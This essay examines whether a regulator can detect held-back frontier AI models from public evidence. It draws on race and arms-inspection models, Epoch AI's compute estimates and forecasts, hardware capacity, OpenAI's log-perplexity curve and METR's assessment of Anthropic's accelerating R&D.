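The model has a big power with advanced weapons and a small power without them. The small power can pay for a weapons programme, which may or may not succeed, and then decides whether to let in inspectors. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who doesn't attack; a hawk, who does; or an opportunist, who attacks if the small power turns out to be unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning more likely to pass weapons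 to terrorists.

That small chance prevents unravelling. An inspector can prove that the small power has weapons but not that its leader is normal. If the small power reveals weapons, the big power may take this as a sign of a crazy leader and attack. An armed state therefore can't count on disclosure to protect it and may stay silent, so the big power can't conclude that a silent state is unarmed. Full ambiguity, in which the small power never reveals its capabilities, is always an equilibrium of the model, and so is full disclosure. Ambiguity depends on the big power fearing a crazy leader's weapons enough. Otherwise, showing weapons would always make an attack less likely, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

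Ambiguity can make both sides safer. Full disclosure exposes an unarmed state to opportunists, which gives it a strong reason to build weapons. When its status is ambiguous, the opportunist's doubt partly protects it, so it has less reason to build them. For some parameter values, all types of big power gain from not knowing. But an opportunist sometimes attacks a state that turns out to be armed, and if such mistakes are common enough, the small power would rather have full disclosure.

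The result depends on the big power being unable to credibly promise that it won't attack if inspectors find nothing. If it could, an unarmed state could safely let inspectors in.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, are less optimistic about ambiguity. In their models, two states choose how much to invest in military capacity and then bargain. Neither has any secrets at the start, but each has reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

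Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a further danger, which comes from monitoring a deal. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying. But the access that allows this can also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. A deal is possible only if

transparency needed to verify the deal ≤ transparency the monitored side can safely allow

If no level of access satisfies both requirements, the two sides may fail to agree on limits that would benefit both. New inspection methods can make such an agreement possible by confirming compliance while revealing less about everything else.

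None of these three works on arms discusses AI, but their arguments weaken two common inferences about it. When a flat model count is accompanied by hints of a powerful secret model, the developer might have no such model and want its rivals or investors to think it does. A developer or state that refuses an inspection might be hiding a model, but it might also be protecting its training methods or hiding that it is behind. Refusal is still some evidence of a hidden model, since a developer with an illegal model has one more reason to refuse. The strength of that evidence depends on how many honest developers would refuse the same inspection, and more of them would refuse an intrusive one.

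### Would an AI race be safer if rivals knew more?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to the first powerful AI. In that race, developers can behave less safely when they no longer have to guess about their rivals, as would be the case if better monitoring revealed every held-back model to everyone.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as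 a disaster.

A high μ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| μ | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
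| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are also weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. When every team's capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety whenever the runner-up is close. With maximum enmity, for example, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Close races also become rarer as μ rises, but more slowly, so public knowledge ends up more dangerous than private knowledge.

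This ranking doesn't always hold, even within the model. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster when all teams' capabilities are public and 78 percent when teams know only their own. Total ignorance is the safest case, but it isn't much use as a policy because a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own models.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest between two states in which the stronger performer may lose through bad luck. If their performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

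e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity as before. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 65 percent chance if m is 6. As m becomes very large, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with high enmity, the switch comes when decisiveness, m, is 6. Below that, cutting corners on safety does less to improve a state's chances, and states that know how they compare with their rivals raise their safety levels faster than states that know only their own capabilities. A weak state can also decide to stop racing if it knows that a rival is far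 ahead. Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know.

In an extension, the loser's safety choices also affect the risk of disaster, because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then invests less in safety, since part of the benefit goes to its rival. This version seems closer to AI development, where several companies may be using powerful unreleased models at once. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, applies the analysis explicitly to AI.

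The historical support is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of private or public information and small or large gap. The missile race is their example of private information and a large gap, although that gap existed only in American estimates. Sputnik is their example of public information and a small gap. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, is their example of private information and a small gap. Their example of public information and a large gap is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states with little nuclear capability choose not to race. These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because the states also differed in many other ways.

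To apply the model, a regulator would need to know how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive in its early, uncertain stages and more decisive near the end, so the same disclosure rule could reduce risk at first and increase it later. The model also takes what each state knows as given, whereas real developers choose what to reveal and try to find out what others have. It leaves out agreements between states, too. Developers who wanted to slow down together would each need some assurance that the others were doing the same, and this could make shared information valuable even in a decisive race.

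In both models, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk only when competitors have it. A regulator that learns of a held-back model and keeps it confidential doesn't reveal to the runner-up how close it is to the leader.

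## Counting large models from outside

A flat count should change the regulator's view less if the people counting would often miss a large model. Many of the published figures come from Epoch AI, whose database holds more than 3,700 AI models. To count a model as above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI has to learn that the model exists and then estimate its training compute, and it can fail at either step.

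### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's size and training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this rule for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, of which 2 (one multiplication and one addition) process the token and 4 go to working out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

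If a developer keeps a model's size secret, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. OpenAI, for instance, said that an early image model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At an assumed 30 percent of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, that comes to 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak, so a wrong guess about that share adds little error compared with not knowing the number of chips or the length of the run.

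When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark (a standard test), and reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI set aside the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which get some of their performance from extra compute used while answering.

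Epoch AI labels each record by its likely error. "Confident" records should be accurate to within a factor of 3, and "likely" ones to within a factor of 10. For "speculative" records the factor is about 30 in either direction, so if a speculative estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷.

The estimation method can determine whether a model is counted. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵, a figure inferred from benchmark scores. But when Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI had paid to train the model, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, and the high ends give 5.6×10²⁶. A count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore probably include GPT-4.5 if it relied on the hardware assumptions, but not if it relied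 on benchmark scores.

### The 2025 forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above various levels of compute. A model is notable if it advanced the state of the art, has many citations or users, cost a lot to train or matters historically.

Epoch AI's forecast starts with the compute of each year's largest training run, estimated by multiplying the money invested in the hardware by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run. Epoch AI places the year's other models below that run using the distribution of compute since 2010, in which a few models come close to the largest and many use far less. It adjusts this distribution to fit the number of models it expects to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to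 publish that year and counts those above the threshold.

The method has six inputs, and Epoch AI varies three of them between scenarios: investment, the number of models near the largest run, and the total number of models. It uses the same ranges of uncertainty in every scenario for the other three: hardware price-performance, the length of the run, and the distribution of compute.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
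|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models published, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop raising their investment, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and many developers train near the frontier. Epoch AI first assumed a $2 trillion cluster for the aggressive scenario, but halved that figure because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity.

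To test the method, the institute fitted a simpler version to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would pass four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5.

For the first few years, the forecast depends most on how many models come near the largest run. Restraint would lower that number, but so would spending compute on post-training instead, and the forecast doesn't separate the two. It also leaves out the effect of regulation. A developer might keep a run just below a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it, which would flatten the count even if the developer had no concern about risk.

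### The count so far

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10²⁶). Epoch AI calls the Opus figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶, so the model may be below 10²⁶.

Grok 4 and the New York Times estimate for GPT-6 Astra bring the tally to four. A complete recount would probably add more models, so the comparison with the forecast is rough. Still, four is far below the median forecast of 30 by the start of 2027, and below even the conservative forecast of 10. The gap to the median is several times the method's usual error over two years.

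The conservative scenario projects a low count because it assumes a plateau in investment, which hasn't happened. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the tally is accurate, lack of money doesn't explain why it is so low.

The record for the largest known training run has hardly moved either. Grok-3, from February 2025, had already used nearly as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5 times a year since 2020. If the record had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4's release, it would have passed 4×10²⁷ by November 2026.

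The record may be out of date. The Epoch AI summary that lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run also lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest known data centre, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. *Trends in AI* instead lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, with the power of 1.5 million H100s. If the summary's data centre entry is out of date, its training run entry may be too.

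### What the count leaves out

To find large models, Epoch AI checks the releases of developers with enough hardware to train them, the top scores on benchmarks, and popular downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes an earlier search that also ran AI keywords through search engines in 15 languages besides English. Chinese-language media were especially useful and led the researchers to many large models they hadn't known about.

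All these sources are public, so the search has almost no chance of finding a model that its developer keeps entirely secret, and failing to find one is almost no evidence that none exists. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that labs may train large models without disclosing them, and say they don't know how many such models there are. The 2025 forecast treats it as likely that the largest models at any given time are publicly known. That may be a sensible assumption for a forecaster, but the regulator wants to find out whether it is true.

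Epoch AI also leaves out variants post-trained from the same base. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. European guidelines instead treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A European regulator and Epoch AI could therefore both count correctly and get different totals.

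Leaving out variants made little difference when post-training used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could scale up the post-training of reasoning models tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months.

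The same article raises a problem with the definition of training compute. When a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute behind the larger one. If the developer releases only the smaller model, the larger one may never be counted, even though customers benefit from it.

Other models are public, but their compute is secret. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have no compute figure, and all eight come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, two of the developers with the most computing power. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are under 10²⁵ FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they are above it. The gaps are larger at lower compute levels. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI reported at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were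 both notable and had a compute estimate.

### Is the stall a gap in the data?

In Epoch AI's data, the number of notable models per year with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. For its aggressive scenario, Epoch AI attributes the whole decline to reporting lag, meaning that it hasn't yet recorded many of the recent models. It therefore assumes that the 25 percent annual growth of 2010 to 2021 continues after 2021.

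A year-old copy of the database provides some evidence for this reading, because the decline begins even earlier in that copy. A real decline would start in the same year in both copies, whereas one caused by lag would start later in the newer copy, as Epoch AI fills in the missing models. But the comparison doesn't show that lag explains all of the decline, and Epoch AI accepts that some of it may be real. The median scenario uses a more cautious 18 percent growth rate.

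Reporting lag is a poor explanation for a flat count above 10²⁶ FLOP. A very large model usually qualifies as notable at once because of its cost, while a small one may need years to reach 1,000 citations. Epoch AI says it generally adds major models within two weeks of release. Missing compute estimates are a likelier explanation. Frontier developers have published fewer training details in recent years, and only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had a known compute estimate.

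Eight models on the mid-2025 list have no compute estimate. If all eight had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the number above that level would rise from two to ten, matching the median forecast for the start of 2026. That is an upper limit and almost certainly too high. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending, it assumed that two of the eight, o1 and an early version of o3, were built on GPT-4o or a smaller version of it, and it estimates that GPT-4o used only 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

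Some of the stall seems to be real. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a count of models above that threshold is right to omit them. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Most likely, developers trained fewer very large models than the trend implied, and Epoch AI couldn't measure some of those they did train. Working out how much each contributed to the shortfall would require the developers' own compute figures. OpenAI has since published a series of log-perplexity values, but these don't show how much compute its models used.

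### Where the compute went

Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 shows how a developer can spend more on compute while its largest training run shrinks. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training, and tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. Epoch AI describes this tenfold saving in pretraining as a rough estimate from limited data.

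OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and good post-training data takes time to collect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was in a hurry because of competition, so it post-trained a smaller model as far as it could. Meanwhile, its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

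OpenAI hasn't confirmed this account, but one of its predictions has held up so far. Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which it did if training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of the models OpenAI released made up 9.6 percent of the research and development spending, or roughly $500 million. They found 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

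These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. The OpenAI total also comes from investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year.

A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending can't rule out a held-back model. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's released models and attributed the rest, about $4.5 billion, to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The breakdown shows that OpenAI had plenty of other uses for its chips, but the remainder would also include any large model that it trained and never released. A secret model that cost as much as the final runs of all the released models combined would make up only about a ninth of that $4.5 billion.

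Serving customers is a weaker explanation at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude took at most an estimated $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The filing doesn't divide that sum further, so it could have gone to a single enormous training run, thousands of small experiments, or staff using an unreleased model all day.

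### What spare capacity proves

Suppose a developer has 200,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed for 90 days:

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6×10²⁶ FLOP

That is enough for six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30 percent of peak speed it would be enough for four, and at 50 percent for seven. Colossus 2 alone, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could complete more than 45 such runs in the same 90 days. Given this much capacity, a flat model count looks suspicious.

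A flat model count is mostly no longer suspicious once the chips' other uses are taken into account. In 2024, final runs of released models took about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending, including the cost of serving users. If the developer with 200,000 chips divided its compute in the same way, its final runs would get about 4×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, less than half of what one run needs. Even twice that share would not be enough for one run. By the same rough calculation, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would provide about 3.7×10²⁶ FLOP for final runs per quarter, less than Grok 4 took to train. Over a year it would be enough for about three runs of that size, so the flat count still needs some explanation, but far less than the raw capacity suggests.

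A developer would own these chips whether it was showing restraint, hiding a model or using them to answer customers' questions, so owning them is almost no evidence for one explanation over another. Chips that look spare from outside may also be fully in use. In its filing, Anthropic describes customer demand that consistently exceeds its available compute.

The regulator would learn more from finding that a company had too little computing capacity. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s complete about 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and in nine months these chips would complete just under 10²⁶ FLOP. If the regulator could be sure that a company had no more than 10,000 H100s, it could nearly rule out a hidden model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

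### Satellites, power and chip sales

The regulator can only rule out a model in this way if it knows how many chips the company has. Satellite images can help, because a large data centre is hard to hide and takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the estimate for GPT-4.5, which came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 chips, even though the site and the developer were known.

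Electricity gives another estimate. Epoch AI's formula multiplies a chip's power rating by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100, rated at 700 watts, therefore needs nearly 1.4 kilowatts, and 200,000 of them need about 275 megawatts.

An observer can estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply, but only by assuming a type of chip. One gigawatt would run about 730,000 H100s. Epoch AI says the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, yet it also says Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, presumably because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Someone who assumed the wrong generation of chip could therefore be off by a factor of two.

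Chip sales cover the whole world, including sites that satellite analysts have not identified. Epoch AI estimates these sales from financial reports and company disclosures. It calculates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, ten times that of the cluster in the capacity sum.

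Sales records don't show who uses the chips, though. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

Estimates for individual developers are correspondingly wide. Epoch AI was less certain about Anthropic's computing power than about OpenAI's. Its range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap equals more than seven clusters of 200,000 chips, each able to complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A regulator who wanted a narrower range would need the company's own records, or inspectors with access to the chips.

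## What internal data showed once outsiders could see them

In November 2026, outsiders saw some of the company records that the regulator would need. OpenAI published a curve of its pretraining progress, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR had also examined the internal models of four companies earlier that year. The regulator can use these records to check what people had inferred from public evidence. Their explanation of OpenAI's progress fits the records well, but many of them, including METR's own staff, seem to have underestimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

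### How log-perplexity works

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, average the logarithms of these probabilities, and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token. A model that always gave the correct token a 40 percent chance would score 0.92, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

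The test text in OpenAI's curve comes from the company's internal code, which OpenAI says it relies on most to judge its pretraining. The table's last column converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
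| OpenAI's recent models | below 0.8 | about 45% or more |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

A small difference between these percentages compounds with every token. Over 100 tokens of code, a model at 0.76 assigns the actual text a probability about 3 million times as high as GPT-4 does.

### OpenAI's flat years

thezvi, who went through the chart point by point, found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Its score was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI seems to have had a better pretrained model in early 2025 than the ones behind several of its later releases. That fits Epoch AI's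 account of GPT-5, in which OpenAI set aside its biggest model and post-trained a smaller one as far as it could.

Over the same years, the abilities of the best public models rose faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90 percent faster. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures of ability compared with a straight-line trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models.

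Some outsiders had also identified the cause before OpenAI published anything. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5 to 25 percent since January. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, it had risen from about 10 to 25 percent. They wrote that these gains came "largely without the need for larger training runs". The scores cover all developers, not just OpenAI, and mostly involve questions with answers that are easy to check. But OpenAI's curve is consistent with them, and OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.

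For the regulator, this is good evidence that compute went to other things in those years. It is weaker evidence against concealment, because OpenAI chose which models to plot and could have shelved a large pretrained model in 2024 and left it off the chart.

### The steep fall in 2026

The curve started to fall again with GPT-5.3. In thezvi's reading, GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's later in-house model is further ahead still. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

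If that is right, OpenAI was already paying for the 2026 improvement while its curve was flat. Outsiders knew from Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising, but they couldn't see what it was spent on. A forecaster who took the flat curve as a sign that pretraining could yield no further gains would have been wrong within months. But outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's explanation from the curve alone, because OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each point.

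It is also hard to tell from a score what a model can do. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only when it moved to the model at about 0.76. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. thezvi accepts the account of the mathematical results but questions how much the lower score explains them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. So an outsider who learned that a held-back model had reached 0.70 would know that its pretraining had gone well, but not whether it could hack into a bank, for example.

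### How far to trust the curve

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's errors on a piece of code add up to 910 and the tokenizer cuts the code into 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.91. With a tokenizer that cuts the same code into 900 tokens, the same total gives 1.01, and the model looks worse although it predicts the code equally well.

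OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its later models were probably somewhat better compared with GPT-4 than the curve suggests, and part of the plateau was slow improvement. The change can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

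The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Random error alone is unlikely to have produced the drop from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, which is 0.15. If errors on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 2, a test of only 10,000 tokens would have a standard error of about 0.02, though the real standard error would be higher because neighbouring tokens in code are related.

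A more serious worry is that one company's code may not represent text in general. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, or on code more like its own, their scores would fall even if they had improved little at anything else. OpenAI recognises the general problem and left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data made their predictions of code a poor guide to their abilities.

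The scale also has an unknown floor, because part of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of GPT-4's avoidable error. If the floor is 0.6, it removed about half. The curve will flatten as models approach the floor. OpenAI expects small gains there to bring larger improvements in ability, so a future plateau could be even more misleading than the last one.

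Microsoft provided a partial check by testing its own MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same data and with the same tokenizer. It got 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, puts in the same range as the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a second company can use the measure, but the result doesn't verify the figures OpenAI gives for its own models. Most developers lack access to OpenAI's test data and use other tokenizers. Suleyman suggests they might compare bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens.

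### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

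*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes long extracts that list what METR could see. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, the history of its pretraining and reinforcement learning, staff numbers, and records of how much its staff used AI. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

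METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had grown before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

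The estimated acceleration depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. The estimate for Anthropic alone may be higher because its growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If its scores had been rising by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, they have accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but against a more typical starting rate of 13.6 points, the factor would be only 1.4.

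METR also warns that the index may overstate progress on messier work because it covers tasks with checkable answers, but thinks it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team, so "about twice as fast" is the view of most of the staff on the project. The evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

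### What the unreleased models added

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR's analysis covered, using the code names Anthropic gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022.

Anthropic had already published an estimate that excluded the newest models, an acceleration of 1.7, in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval, so readers of the system card already had most of the answer.

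The unreleased models mattered more for judging the pattern of progress. thezvi notes that on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the old rate. A single leap looks the same as a lasting acceleration until people can compare later models. Some of those later models already existed, but outsiders couldn't see them. thezvi thinks the single-leap explanation doesn't fit the data once the internal models are included.

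Outsiders had been trying to interpret that leap since the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, two months later, into an increase in the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Opus 4.6, that length was about 12 hours of human work. The paper calculated that it had doubled 2.86 times, to 87 hours, for Mythos Preview. A result that large from one pair of models could easily be a fluke or an effect of the conversion.

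Revenue was no clearer. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) charts the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. On a logarithmic scale it looks like a straight line, which would mean steady exponential growth, but the annual growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the change came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. Faster revenue growth could therefore reflect one company's commercial success as much as faster technical progress.

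METR's staff had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to prevent a marked acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. thezvi says he was surprised that so many people found the result surprising, since the companies had been saying much the same for months. Some of the error came from people discounting what the companies said, which was a reasonable habit because such statements are easy to make, but it misled them here.

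Ordinary delay is enough to explain why Anthropic hadn't released the three models. The oldest had finished training about four months before METR published, and developers normally spend months testing and refining a model before release. Unless other evidence emerges about Anthropic's reasons, the three models aren't evidence of restraint or concealment.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

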